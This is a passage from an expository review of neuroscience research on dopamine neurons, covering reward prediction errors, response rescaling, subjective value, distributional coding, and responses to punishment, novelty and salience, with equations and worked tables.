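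Using pictures to predict juice avoids one of these problems, because a picture that predicts more juice need not be a stronger stimulus. One monkey learned five pictures that predicted average volumes between 0 and 0.25 ml. The average response of 57 neurons rose with the predicted volume, although it did not distinguish the two lowest volumes. A picture that predicted a certain 0.15 ml produced a larger response than one that predicted a 50% chance of 0.15 ml, but a smaller response than one that predicted a 50% chance of 0.5 ml. Neurons that were more sensitive to amount also tended to be more sensitive to probability, which suggests that they combine the two, although the correlation was modest (R² = 0.23).

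The change in firing was also small. A typical neuron in this monkey fired 11.5 more impulses per second for each additional millilitre, so it fired only about 3 more impulses per second for the best picture than for the worst. In a second monkey, the slope was less than half as steep. Any brain area relying on this signal would have to pool many neurons to distinguish neighbouring amounts.

The most informative test delivered the same volume of liquid after two different predictions. One picture meant 0.05 or 0.15 ml with equal probability, and another meant 0.15 or 0.5 ml. The 0.15 ml drop raised firing after the first picture and lowered it after the second. The difference was highly significant across 53 neurons, and significant in 19 of them individually. Neither the liquid's volume nor its physical impact can explain this result, because both were the same in each case. Surprise cannot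 explain it either, because an unsigned error would not raise firing in one case and lower it in the other.

In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory kept the amount of juice constant and varied its probability. Two monkeys learned pictures that predicted juice with a probability of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, while the researchers recorded 188 neurons. The response to juice shrank steadily as its probability rose, and almost disappeared when the juice was certain. A straight line accounted for 97% of the variation in the median response in one monkey and 92% in the other, though each line was fitted to only a handful of points. Firing fell when the juice failed to arrive. It tended to fall further when juice had been more likely, but this trend was not statistically significant in either monkey. The experiment gives good evidence that unexpected juice and missing juice change firing in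 opposite directions and that bursts are graded, but only weak evidence that pauses are.

In about 29% of these neurons, firing also rose slowly before the outcome. This rise tracked uncertainty, since it was strongest when the chance of reward was 50% and absent when the outcome was certain. Its strength was unrelated to the strength of the same neuron's burst. A single dopamine neuron can therefore signal value with a fast burst and uncertainty with a slower rise, and a method that averages over several seconds would mix the two.

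### Predicting the response on each trial

These experiments compare averages over a few conditions, but Bayer and Glimcher tested whether prediction errors could account for firing from one trial to the next. Two monkeys chose when to move their eyes to a target. Movements within a hidden time window earned between 0.2 and 0.28 ml of water, with later movements earning more. The window shifted about every 100 trials, so the monkeys often received more or less water than on recent trials.

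Under Rescorla and Wagner's rule, an expectation is a weighted average of past rewards. Writing it out in full gives

δ = r(now) − αr(1 trial ago) − α(1 − α)r(2 trials ago) − α(1 − α)²r(3 trials ago) − …

With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights are 1, −0.5, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. The theory therefore predicts that firing rises with the current reward and falls with previous ones, with older rewards mattering less. If a neuron tracked only the current amount, the weights on past rewards would be zero.

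Bayer and Glimcher used a regression to find the weights that best predicted each neuron's firing from the current reward and the previous ten, without assuming this pattern in advance. The weights closely matched the theory, with the last six or seven rewards counting. Reward history significantly affected 44 of the 50 neurons and explained an average of 29% of the variation in their firing. Much of the rest could be chance, because each measurement contains few impulses. When they pooled the neurons and used only rewarded trials, the figure was 43%, so the fit does not come merely from a difference between reward and no reward.

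When the current reward exceeded the weighted average of past rewards, firing increased roughly linearly with the difference, reaching three or four times the resting rate in one neuron. This is good evidence that individual cells carry a graded signal, whereas an average over many cells could look graded even if each cell responded in an all-or-nothing way. When the reward was more than about 0.1 ml below the average, the neurons stopped firing altogether, so a larger shortfall could not reduce firing further.

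Bayer and Glimcher suggested that a separate brain system might carry the negative errors. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* offers another explanation, that a longer pause in firing could indicate a larger disappointment, so researchers need to measure the whole pause. A neuron silent for 600 milliseconds has the same firing rate during its pause as one silent for 300, and a short, fixed window would miss the difference.

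The neurons' prediction errors also did not predict how the monkeys adjusted their timing on the next trial. The monkeys were highly practised, and Bayer and Glimcher concluded that they were relying mainly on another strategy while the neurons kept computing prediction errors. A good match between firing and a learning model therefore does not show that the animal is using the signal to learn the task.

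### Responses that adjust to the range of rewards

In an experiment by Tobler and colleagues, each of three pictures signalled a 50% chance of juice, and the amount was 0.05, 0.15 or 0.5 ml depending on the picture. The prediction errors for winning were therefore 0.025, 0.075 and 0.25 ml. Despite this tenfold range, the 57 neurons responded almost identically to all three wins, which the standard model did not predict. The neurons had distinguished the same volumes when no picture came first, so they were not simply insensitive to amount.

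In *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, Schultz proposes that the response reflects the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the rewards on offer, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. For two equally likely outcomes, the standard deviation is half the distance between them. A win exceeds the average by that same amount, so its scaled error is always +1.

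A response that signalled only "better than expected" would also be the same for all three wins, so this experiment cannot distinguish a rescaled error from an all-or-nothing signal. The following calculation shows how the probability experiment can distinguish them.

| Prediction | Reward received | Signed error | Error divided by standard deviation | Sign only | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
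| 0 or 0.05 ml, equal odds | 0.05 ml | +0.025 ml | +1 | +1 | About the same for all three volumes |
| 0 or 0.15 ml, equal odds | 0.15 ml | +0.075 ml | +1 | +1 | About the same for all three volumes |
| 0 or 0.5 ml, equal odds | 0.5 ml | +0.25 ml | +1 | +1 | About the same for all three volumes |
| 1 drop with probability 0.25 | 1 drop | +0.75 drop | +1.73 | +1 | Largest of the three probabilities |
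| 1 drop with probability 0.5 | 1 drop | +0.5 drop | +1 | +1 | Intermediate |
| 1 drop with probability 0.75 | 1 drop | +0.25 drop | +0.58 | +1 | Smallest of the three probabilities |

Only the error divided by the standard deviation fits both experiments. The response is graded, but its scale depends on the situation. An observer could not tell from the neurons' response to the juice alone whether the monkey had won 0.05 or 0.5 ml.

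The animal can still learn absolute amounts. On the same trials, the response to the picture was larger when the picture promised more juice. In theory, rescaling also leaves the final learned value unchanged, because dividing every error by the same positive number does not change where the errors cancel out. With a fixed learning rate, however, the value of the 0.5 ml gamble would approach its average ten times more slowly than that of the 0.05 ml gamble, unless another part of the brain corrected for the scale. The benefit of rescaling is that learning remains stable when rewards vary widely.

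Gershman (2017) considers rescaling a serious problem for the original theory because it seems to depart from the principles of reinforcement learning that made the theory attractive. He proposes that the dopamine system tracks uncertainty about future reward as well as a best estimate, and argues that this accounts for rescaling while keeping the prediction error.

*Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a different experiment, in mice, in which a bigger reward could produce a smaller response. The mice learned to expect one of two fixed amounts, and their dopamine neurons did not respond to either. On rare trials, the mice received an amount in between. The neurons fired more when it was slightly above the smaller amount, and less when it was slightly below the larger one. The most likely explanation is that the mice used the reward to judge which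 of the two amounts they had been due, and then noticed the difference.

### Volume and subjective value

The volume of juice is only a proxy for its value to the animal, so researchers also infer that value from the animal's choices. If a monkey picks a small drop now as often as a large drop later, the two have the same subjective value. In one experiment, delays of 4, 8 and 16 seconds reduced the subjective value of a reward by about 25%, 50% and 75%, compared with a 2-second delay. The longer the delay a picture predicted, the less the dopamine neurons responded to it, although the amount of juice stayed the same.

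The same approach works for flavour. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* shows a neuron from a monkey that preferred blackcurrant to orange juice when the amounts were equal. After a picture that predicted either juice with equal probability, the neuron fired more when blackcurrant came and less when orange came. Because the volume was the same, this is strong evidence that the difference in firing was not due to the amount of liquid in the mouth.

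Utility is the economists' term for how much an amount is worth to whoever receives it, and it need not rise in proportion to the amount. Experimenters can measure it by offering a choice between a certain amount and a gamble. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between 0.7 ml for certain and an even gamble between nothing and 1.2 ml. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of 1.2 ml at 1, then 0.7 ml has a utility of 0.5. Offering more gambles between amounts of known utility gives further points on the utility curve.

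*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compared monkeys' utility curves with the responses of 83 dopamine neurons. The monkeys saw pictures that predicted equal chances of receiving 0.1 or 0.4 ml of juice, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, or 0.9 or 1.2 ml. In every gamble, the better outcome exceeded the average by 0.15 ml, and the standard deviation was also 0.15 ml. Neurons that tracked volume should therefore have responded equally to all three wins, whether or not they rescaled their responses by the standard deviation. Instead, the responses were larger where the monkey's utility curve was steeper, meaning where the animal valued the extra juice more.

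Even an individual's preferences change from moment to moment. In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) taught monkeys to bid for juice. A winning bidder paid a randomly drawn price instead of its own bid, so the best strategy was to bid exactly what the juice was worth to it. The monkeys' bids for identical amounts varied from trial to trial, and the dopamine neurons' responses varied with them. When the monkeys made similar bids for different amounts, the responses were similar too.

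Effort also affects dopamine responses. Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019), in *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, found that monkeys' dopamine neurons responded more strongly to a reward after a costly action than after an easier one, and that the monkeys learned faster after the costly action. Effort may make the reward more valuable to the animal, but the reward in the formula is then not simply the amount delivered. Because the formula can accommodate such effects, the theory is harder to disprove unless researchers measure value independently of the neurons, as in the auction.

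The monkeys in the utility experiment completed more than 10,000 trials with each gamble, and those in the auction practised for several years. After this much training, researchers can be confident that the animals know the odds, but the results don't show how dopamine neurons behave when an animal is new to a task. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) describes rats that had to learn new rewards in each block of trials. Their neurons fired more when an unexpected reward came and less when an expected one did not, and both changes faded as the rats learned. But only 13 of 44 neurons showed a significant increase, and 7 a significant decrease. The analysis compared only the first and last five trials of a block, so it could easily have missed weaker effects.

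### Subtraction and a common response curve

In the formula, the learner subtracts the expected reward from the reward it receives. The brain could instead divide the received reward by the expected one. Suppose three unexpected rewards of increasing size add 4, 8 and 12 impulses per second to a neuron's firing. If expecting the rewards subtracts 3 from each response, the responses become 1, 5 and 9, which are still 4 apart. If it halves each response, they become 2, 4 and 6, which are only 2 apart.

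In 2015, Neir Eshel, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues measured how dopamine neurons in mice responded to different amounts of water, given either without warning or after an odour that predicted it. They had genetically modified the mice so that light made dopamine neurons fire, which identified the cells much more reliably than the shape of their impulses. The odour reduced the response by roughly the same amount at every reward size, as expected if the brain subtracts predicted reward from actual reward. Nearby neurons that inhibit dopamine cells seem to provide part of the subtracted signal, since changing their activity changed the dopamine response to reward.

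This finding is compatible with rescaling, in which the brain subtracts the average reward and then divides the difference by the spread of rewards on offer. Eshel and colleagues used the same range of amounts with and without the odour, so they tested the subtraction but not the division.

In 2016 the same group compared individual neurons and found that their response curves all seemed to have the same shape, though some cells responded more strongly than others. This would make the signal robust, because any group of dopamine neurons would convey much the same information as any other.

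### Do neurons differ in what they expect?

Dabney and colleagues challenged this account in 2020, using recordings from Uchida's laboratory of a few dozen neurons. They looked for each neuron's reversal point, the amount of reward at which its response changes from a decrease in firing to an increase. The water rewards ranged from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If every neuron had the same response curve, scaled up or down, all would reverse at the same amount, because multiplying a curve by a positive number doesn't move the point where it crosses zero.

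The neurons had different reversal points, so some fired more after fairly small rewards and others only after larger ones. Reversal points calculated from half the trials predicted those from the other half, so the differences were not just noise. Neurons with high reversal points also responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as distributional learning theory predicts for optimistic learners. Dabney and colleagues could use the whole group's responses to reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards that the mice had experienced.

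A neuron with a low resting rate may appear to respond more to positive errors than to negative ones simply because its firing has little room to fall. That limit alone would not explain why such a neuron's response should reverse at a larger reward, so the link between the two measurements is the most persuasive part of the evidence. Still, the differences between neurons were subtle enough that the earlier analysis treated the neurons as uniform, and the recordings all came from one laboratory.

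Later studies extend the idea more than they replicate it. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* found the same link between optimism and asymmetric responses in monkeys, but in neurons of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. It also found that individual neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. To its authors' knowledge, this was the first test of how distributional learning should unfold over time.

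*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) grouped dopamine neurons by the part of the striatum they probably connect to. The researchers fitted separate learning rates for positive and negative errors to each neuron, then simulated learners built from each group. In the simulations, two groups estimated rewards more accurately than a mixture of all the neurons. Two others consistently underestimated rewards, so they would keep releasing dopamine after a fully predicted reward. If the real groups behave like these simulations, different regions of the striatum receive different estimates of the same reward, and a recording from one group could not represent the whole dopamine system.

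## Single-neuron recordings: responses to painful, intense and new events

Dopamine neurons also fire after events that bring no reward, such as a loud noise, a flash of light, a puff of air to the face or the opening of an empty box. In a 2000 review, Jon Horvitz argued that these responses are too widespread to count as exceptions to a theory of reward. He and his colleagues had found that clicks and flashes unrelated to food made dopamine neurons in awake cats fire in bursts. He proposed that dopamine neurons respond to a broad class of arousing events, of which rewards are only one kind.

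### Cells that respond to good and bad events alike

Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka tested this in monkeys in 2009. The monkeys learned that some pictures predicted juice and others predicted an unpleasant but harmless puff of air to the face. A signed value signal should rise after a juice picture and fall after an air-puff picture. Some dopamine neurons followed this pattern, but a larger number fired more after both kinds of picture. Some also fired more after the juice and the puff themselves, especially when the monkey could not predict them.

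Most dopamine neurons lie in two midbrain clusters, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area. The cells that fired more after air-puff pictures tended to lie towards the upper, outer part of the substantia nigra. Those that fired less tended to lie lower and nearer the midline, some of them in the ventral tegmental area. In anaesthetised rats, painful foot shocks inhibited dopamine neurons in the upper part of the ventral tegmental area and excited those in the lower part. The researchers labelled each rat cell and confirmed chemically that it was a dopamine neuron, so the difference can't be explained by some of the cells being of another type.

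In 2010 Bromberg-Martin, Matsumoto and Hikosaka proposed that dopamine neurons carry three signals. Value-coding cells fire more after good events and less after bad ones. Cells that code motivational salience fire more after both. The third signal, alerting, is a fast burst in both types of cell when something unexpected happens that might matter. An animal could use all three signals, because it should attend to both good and bad events but approach only the good ones.

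DeYoung (2013), in *The neuromodulator of exploration*, bases a theory of personality on this division. He suggests that value-coding cells drive the pursuit of specific rewards, while salience-coding cells drive curiosity. As evidence that information is itself rewarding, he cites experiments in which monkeys preferred to learn in advance what reward was coming, and their dopamine activity tracked that preference. The two labels are hard to separate in these experiments, because if a monkey values information, a value-coding cell ought to respond to a picture that offers it.

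### Does the burst come too early?

Another argument against value is that the dopamine burst may come too soon to reflect it. According to Redgrave's *What Is Reinforced by Phasic Dopamine Signals?*, the burst starts 70 to 100 milliseconds after an unexpected event and lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds. To compute a reward prediction error in that time, the brain would have to identify the object, work out its value and compare that with what it expected. An animal usually needs longer just to turn its eyes towards something that has appeared at the edge of its view. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *Is the short-latency dopamine response too short to signal reward error?*, therefore proposed a different role for the burst in learning.

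Redgrave and Gurney (2006) argue in *The short-latency dopamine signal* that only limited sensory information can reach dopamine neurons so soon after an event. Redgrave's group took the main source of this early visual information to be the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that detects sudden changes in a scene but provides little detail about the object. They suggested that the dopamine burst helps the brain discover which features of the situation and which of the animal's own actions caused the unexpected event. Suppose a rat brushes against a lever and a light comes on. Even if the light had no value, a burst at that moment could strengthen the connection between the light and what the rat was just doing, so that the rat repeats the movement and learns that it controls the light.

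The argument is strongest for a new object in an unexpected place. In most recordings, though, the monkeys have seen the same few pictures thousands of times in the same spot, and may need very little processing to recognise them. In a later experiment that Redgrave took part in, inactivating part of the superior colliculus did not abolish the fast response to reward-predicting cues, which weakened the anatomical part of the argument. By his own figures, the burst ends between 170 and 300 milliseconds after the event, so its later part could still reflect value by distinguishing good events from bad ones, even if its beginning could not.

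### A fast response followed by a graded one

Wolfram Schultz accepts that the start of the burst is unselective. In *The phasic dopamine signal maturing*, Schultz, Stauffer and Lak (2017) propose that any sufficiently strong event makes the neurons fire briefly. In their account, the brain identifies the event and works out its value over the next tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Firing then rises above the resting rate if the event is better than predicted, or falls below it if the event is worse. The new prediction lasts until the outcome arrives.

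Neurons elsewhere in the brain respond in a similar sequence. When a monkey searches a display for a target, some neurons in its visual and eye-movement areas at first respond equally to targets and distractors, then distinguish them 50 to 120 milliseconds later. In the amygdala, which also processes rewards, neurons respond to value 60 to 300 milliseconds after the initial sensory response.

With simple pictures, the two parts of the dopamine response overlap because the monkey recognises the picture quickly. In 2010 Nomoto and colleagues separated them by making recognition slower. To earn a reward, monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots and reported which way it was drifting. They were right about 49% of the time when the dots moved at random and they had to guess, 85% when a quarter of the dots moved together, and 99% when half did.

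The neurons gave the same brief burst when the dots appeared in all three conditions, then returned to their resting rate. They fired again as the monkey indicated its choice, more strongly when a reward was more likely. When the reward came, they responded more strongly if it had been less likely. If the reward is worth 1 unit, the prediction errors at that point are 0.51, 0.15 and 0.01, and the responses shrank in the same order, so the early burst had not disrupted the prediction.

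The neurons respond to juice in the same sequence, because every delivery starts alike and the monkey can judge the amount only when the flow stops. The early response was the same for amounts from 0.1 to 1.2 ml, while the later response grew with the amount. Schultz and colleagues also describe monkeys learning new pictures that predicted a reward with a probability of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Over about 30 trials, the early response to all three pictures shrank as they became familiar, while the later response came to differ more between them. A single signal that only detected notable events would not change in both ways at once.

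### What enlarges the early response

Four factors make the early response larger. The simplest is intensity, or physical salience. A 90-decibel sound produced a larger early response than a 72-decibel one, although neither was unpleasant.

A rewarding context has a similar effect. The neurons responded only weakly when monkeys saw unrewarded pictures in a separate setting from the one where they received juice. They responded much more when the same pictures appeared among the juice trials, with the same background and the juice spout in place.

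Dopamine neurons are also more likely to respond to an unpleasant cue if it resembles a reward cue. In one experiment, a visual stimulus that predicted an air puff excited 16% of dopamine neurons when the reward cue was a sound, but 65% when the reward cue was visual too. This could account for some of the cells that air-puff cues excited in Matsumoto and Hikosaka's experiment, where some pictures predicted juice and others predicted air puffs. However, they presented the two sets of pictures in separate blocks of trials, which should have made them harder to confuse.

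The last factor is novelty. One neuron fired strongly the first ten times the door of an empty box sprang open in front of a monkey. Sixty trials later, the neuron responded much less, and the monkey looked towards the box less.

Schultz argues that all four factors are signs that an event might be a reward, so an early response to them gives the animal a head start of some tens of milliseconds. False alarms do little harm because the value signal arrives before the animal has acted. He also thinks the early response misled researchers who tested dopamine neurons without any rewards. Such experiments have no reward value to distinguish, so the neurons show only the early response, which looks like a signal for attention.

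The early response depends partly on surprise, but it does not behave like a full prediction error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* compares an experiment in which juice came on 75% of trials with one in which an unrewarded picture appeared on 75% of trials. The neurons paused when the juice was missing but not when the picture was. They responded more to a picture that the monkey had not expected. A signed error for pictures would have produced a pause when the picture was missing. An unsigned error would have been three times as large when the picture was missing (0.75) as when it appeared (0.25). The early response seems to require an actual event, and surprise makes it larger.

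### Physical impact and unpleasantness

A strong puff of air is both more intense and more unpleasant than a weak one. Most earlier studies had used only one kind of punishment, so they could not tell which property the neurons followed. In 2013 Christopher Fiorillo and his colleagues used several kinds at different intensities and measured how unpleasant the animals found each one. They could then estimate the effect of each property separately, using a regression of roughly this form:

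firing = a × intensity + b × value + constant

They fitted the weights a and b at successive moments after the stimulus. Intensity affected firing early and value later, as the two-part account predicts. The extra firing after punishments varied with their intensity, not their unpleasantness.

Fiorillo concluded that dopamine neurons respond to evidence for and against reward but are insensitive to unpleasantness. In other recordings, the neurons pause after unpleasant events, which would put those events at the negative end of the same scale as reward. If Fiorillo is right, the signal is signed only with respect to reward, so missing juice and a painful shock do not lie on one dopamine scale, and the brain needs another signal to learn how bad the shock was. He and his colleagues did find that adding an unpleasant liquid to juice reduced the neurons' response to the juice, but the mixture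 may just have been less rewarding than juice alone.

Schultz and colleagues infer that dopamine neurons vary along a single continuum of sensitivity to intensity, rather than falling into separate value and salience types. In an especially sensitive neuron, the early burst could hide the later pause. They accept that some neurons may respond to unpleasantness itself, but want experiments to rule out physical impact first. Physical impact works less well as an explanation for the responses to pictures in Matsumoto and Hikosaka's experiment, since a picture that predicts an air puff has no more physical impact than any other picture. Resemblance to a reward cue would have to explain those responses instead.

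Recordings in mice have since made it harder to attribute every response to intensity. Watabe-Uchida and Uchida (2019) review work showing that dopamine neurons connected to the tail of the striatum respond to threats. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* adds that air puffs and loud sounds excite these cells, while rewards have little effect. Quinine, a bitter substance that mice avoid, does not excite them. In another group of cells, training shifted the response from a foot shock to a cue that predicted it, although the cue had not become more intense. But these cells did not pause when the expected shock failed to come, so they do not carry a full prediction error for shocks.

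Schultz suggests that such cells might detect things that cause fear rather than disgust. He also notes that fruit flies have about 130 dopamine neurons that code reward and 12 that code punishment. A specialised threat detector would differ from a general signal of motivational salience, which should also respond to rewards and to quinine.

### Uncertainty as an explanation of the early burst

Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, show how a signed prediction error alone could produce a burst after an unrewarded event. They start from a recording in which a monkey faced two boxes, one that always contained food and one that never did. The neurons fired when either door opened, but the burst for the empty box was smaller and shorter, and a pause of about 100 milliseconds often followed it.

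Suppose the food is worth 2 units, either door is equally likely to open, and the monkey cannot predict when one will open. For a moment after hearing and seeing a door move, the monkey cannot tell which one it is. The value of that state is 1 unit, the average of 2 and 0.

| Moment | Value if the food door opened | TD error | Value if the empty door opened | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the door opens | 0 | – | 0 | – |
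| A door has moved, but the brain does not know which | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| The brain has identified the door | 2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The early burst is the same in both cases because the brain has the same information. The pause then cancels it if there turns out to be no food. Kakade and Dayan point out that the neurons did not pause again later, when food would have arrived, so the monkey was no longer expecting any. The blocking recordings in the previous section also support this conclusion.

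This explains much of what Schultz attributes to context and resemblance, and does so without a separate detection signal. It also answers part of the timing argument, because the brain can compute a prediction error before it knows exactly what has appeared. It needs only a rough estimate of how good such things tend to be, which can improve a moment later.

### Novelty as a bonus

New objects need another explanation, because an animal may have no reason to mistake them for food. Kakade and Dayan propose that the brain adds a bonus to them, a fictitious amount of reward or value that encourages exploration. Programmers use similar bonuses in artificial learners. Kakade and Dayan, in *Dopamine Bonuses*, distinguish exploration bonuses from shaping bonuses. An exploration bonus, b, adds to the reward. With a discount factor of 1, the TD error becomes

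δ = r + b + V(next) − V(now)

A shaping bonus, F, adds to the value of each situation:

δ = r + [V(next) + F(next)] − [V(now) + F(now)]

If a new picture predicts no reward and has a novelty bonus of 1, an exploration bonus and a shaping bonus both produce an error of +1 when the picture appears. The shaping bonus also produces an error of −1 when the picture disappears, because the bonus is then gone. These two errors cancel, so a shaping bonus can draw an animal towards new things without changing which policy earns the most reward overall. An exploration bonus is not cancelled, so it could keep an animal returning to something useless until the novelty wears off. Dopamine neurons sometimes pause after a novelty burst, which resembles the pattern from a shaping bonus, but other mechanisms could also cause a pause.

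If the bonus account is correct, a novelty response is part of a signed value signal, even though the new stimulus itself has brought no reward. The account does not easily explain why physically weak stimuli fail to activate dopamine neurons even when they are new. If novelty alone earned a bonus, a faint new picture should also produce a burst, as long as the monkey noticed it.

Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, relates novelty to the speed of learning. Animals that have met a cue many times without consequence are slow to learn about it afterwards, and the dopamine response to the cue also develops slowly. The original TD model cannot explain this, because the earlier encounters produce no prediction error and so change nothing. Gershman's model can, because the learner's uncertainty about a cue sets how fast it learns. For a single cue whose value does not drift,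 the learning rate is

α = u / (u + s)

where u is the variance of the learner's estimate of the cue's value and s is the variance of the random noise in rewards. If both start at 1, the learning rate for a new cue is 0.5. After nine encounters without reward, u falls to 0.1 and the learning rate to about 0.09. A reward of 1 unit therefore raises the value of a new cue to 0.5, but raises that of the familiar cue only to 0.09.

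This model explains why animals learn faster about new things, but not why dopamine neurons fire when a new thing first appears, because its expected value is then 0 and there is no prediction error. The model's rescaling even makes dopamine responses smaller when reward is more uncertain. A complete theory of novelty might therefore need both a bonus and a changing learning rate.

### Varied responses in a virtual maze

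The tasks so far were simple enough that researchers could tell which event caused which response. This was much harder in Engelhard and colleagues' virtual maze. Mice ran down a corridor as towers appeared on both sides, and at the end they had to turn towards the side with more towers to get a reward. The researchers recorded more than 300 neurons in the ventral tegmental area by imaging calcium, which rises inside a cell when it fires. This method records many cells at once, but it is too slow to reliably separate an early response from a later one.

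Before the reward, different neurons responded to different variables, including the towers, the mouse's position and its running speed, and neighbouring neurons tended to respond to similar ones. At the end of the trial, far more neurons responded to the reward. Schultz cautions in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* that some of these variables may be correlated, since a mouse that expects a reward may also run faster. Still, classifying the cells as value-coding or salience-coding does not describe this variety well.

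In Witten and Daw's revised model, each neuron computes a prediction error from only some features of the situation. Suppose the value of a moment in the maze is the sum of a part that depends on position and a part that depends on the towers. When a new tower appears, the position part rises from 0.4 to 0.45 and the tower part rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A neuron that receives only position information signals an error of +0.05, and one that receives only tower information signals +0.2. Together they signal the full error of +0.25, but a researcher who recorded only the second neuron might conclude that it detects towers.

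The model also explains why cells can respond differently during the run but alike to reward, if information about the reward reaches all of them. Joshua Dudman objected in The Transmitter that the model matches the data only qualitatively. Researchers also risk calling any response a prediction error over whatever feature causes it. To avoid this, they would have to show that a neuron's response to a feature depends on how well that feature predicts reward.

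### Observations that would count against each account

Each account leaves some results unexplained, but each also rules something out.

| Account | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Some cells signal motivational salience | The same cells respond to intense punishments but ignore gentle ones that the animal dislikes just as much |
| The burst comes too early to reflect value | The very start of the burst differs between good and bad objects of equal intensity, even when they appear in unpredictable places |
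| A fast detection response comes before a graded value response | The later response increases with unpleasantness while intensity stays the same |
| The early burst reflects brief uncertainty about reward | The early burst stays the same when rewarded events become more common |
| Novelty adds a bonus to value | Animals show no tendency to explore the new things that cause the largest bursts |
| Each cell computes an error over some features | Cells keep responding to a feature after the animal has learned that it no longer predicts reward |

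Detection and brief uncertainty are especially hard to separate, because both predict an early burst followed by a correction. It would help to vary the loudness of the doors independently of the proportion of trials with food. If the food door opened on 80% of trials, the uncertain state would be worth 1.6 units instead of 1. Under Kakade and Dayan's explanation, the early burst would then be 60% larger for both doors, and the correction after the empty door would grow from −1 to −1.6. Making both doors equally louder should change neither the burst nor the correction, provided that the monkey still took as long to tell the doors apart. If the early burst grew anyway, uncertainty about food could not explain the increase, and part of the burst must be a response to physical salience.

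## Dopamine release measured across brain regions

Firing in the midbrain is only an indirect measure of how much dopamine reaches the cells that learn from it. Different groups of dopamine neurons supply different regions, and nearby cells can change how much dopamine a fibre releases. Since about 2018, researchers have been able to measure release itself in awake animals, using sensors that glow when dopamine is present. Many of these measurements come from the nucleus accumbens, which lies in the lower front part of the striatum and has a central core and a surrounding shell.

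### What a fibre picks up

In fibre photometry, researchers inject a virus that carries the gene for a dopamine sensor, and nearby cells make the sensor. An implanted glass fibre, about 0.4 mm wide, shines blue light on the cells and carries their glow back to a detector. Under violet light the glow barely depends on dopamine, so researchers also record it to correct for movement and fading. They then divide the response by the signal's usual variation before the event. The result measures how unusual the response is, not the concentration of dopamine, so a response twice as large in one region as in another does not mean twice as much dopamine.

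The optical fibre averages over a volume a few hundred micrometres across. If half the dopamine axons there released more after a shock and half released less, the signal could stay flat. The signal is also averaged over time. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues, 2026) used a sensor that takes about 50 milliseconds to brighten and more than half a second to fade, so a burst of firing followed quickly by a pause can look like a single bump.

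### Rises after shocks, sugar and quinine

Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core signals perceived saliency*, first reproduced the classic result. Mice learned to poke their noses into a hole for sugar water when a sound came on. As they learned, the dopamine release that followed the sound grew, and the release that followed the sugar water shrank.

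The same mice then learned that another sound warned of up to 20 foot shocks, which they could prevent or stop by poking a different hole. A light marked the end of the danger. Dopamine release rose after a shock, and the rise grew as the mice got better at avoiding shocks. If dopamine carried a signed error about value, release should have fallen after a shock. The light raised dopamine release most before training, when the mice could not yet have learned that it meant safety.

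Kutlu and colleagues next varied the strength of each event. Dopamine release rose more after stronger shocks (0.3 to 1.7 milliamps), after 30 microlitres of sugar water than after 10, and after larger volumes of quinine. The larger volumes took longer to deliver, so the sugar water and quinine comparisons can't separate amount from duration. A value signal could also explain the sugar water result, since an unusually large serving would produce a positive prediction error. It has more trouble explaining the shock and quinine results, where dopamine release increased with the amount of something unpleasant.

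The response depended on previous shocks as well as on shock strength. When the mice received 12 identical shocks, the dopamine rise shrank with each one. After 50 weak shocks, it had disappeared. A stronger shock then brought it back, but it was no larger than after the first weak shock.

In another experiment, mice that had learned to poke for sugar received a shock instead. This outcome was much worse than they expected, yet dopamine release rose. When the familiar sound next came on, it caused a larger rise than before, even though it now predicted a shock.

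Kutlu and colleagues conclude that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core tracks "perceived saliency", which they define as the intensity of an event multiplied by the attention the animal gives it. In their model, attention increases with novelty, which is the overall mismatch between what the animal predicts and what happens. Perceived saliency therefore combines physical, novelty and surprise salience. The researchers took the model's constants from earlier work on conditioning rather than tuning them to fit the dopamine data.

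### Do these results rule out prediction errors?

Kutlu and colleagues base their case against prediction errors largely on trials where an expected shock was omitted. Mice heard a five-second tone followed by a shock, 11 times in a row. In the next session, the shock followed the tone on only 80% of trials. Dopamine release rose whether or not the shock came, but it rose less when the shock was omitted.

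The table shows the values that three kinds of prediction error would take here, if a shock counts as −1 unit of value and the mice had learned the 80% chance. The "event error" is positive when something happens unexpectedly and negative when something expected doesn't happen, whether the event is good or bad.

| Event | Signed value error | Signed event error | Unsigned error | Observed release |
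|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock arrives | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 | Larger rise |
| Shock is missing | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | Smaller rise |

None of the three errors fits both rows. The value error correctly predicts a rise when the shock is missing but wrongly predicts a fall when it arrives. The event error has the opposite problem. The unsigned error predicts two rises, but in the wrong order.

This rules out a pure prediction error of any of these kinds, but not a mixture. If the physical impact of a shock adds 2 units to the signed value error, the signal is 1.8 when the shock arrives and 0.8 when it is omitted, which matches the observed order. Adding 2 units to the unsigned error instead gives 2.2 and 0.8, which also matches. The two-component account from the previous section is a mixture of this kind.

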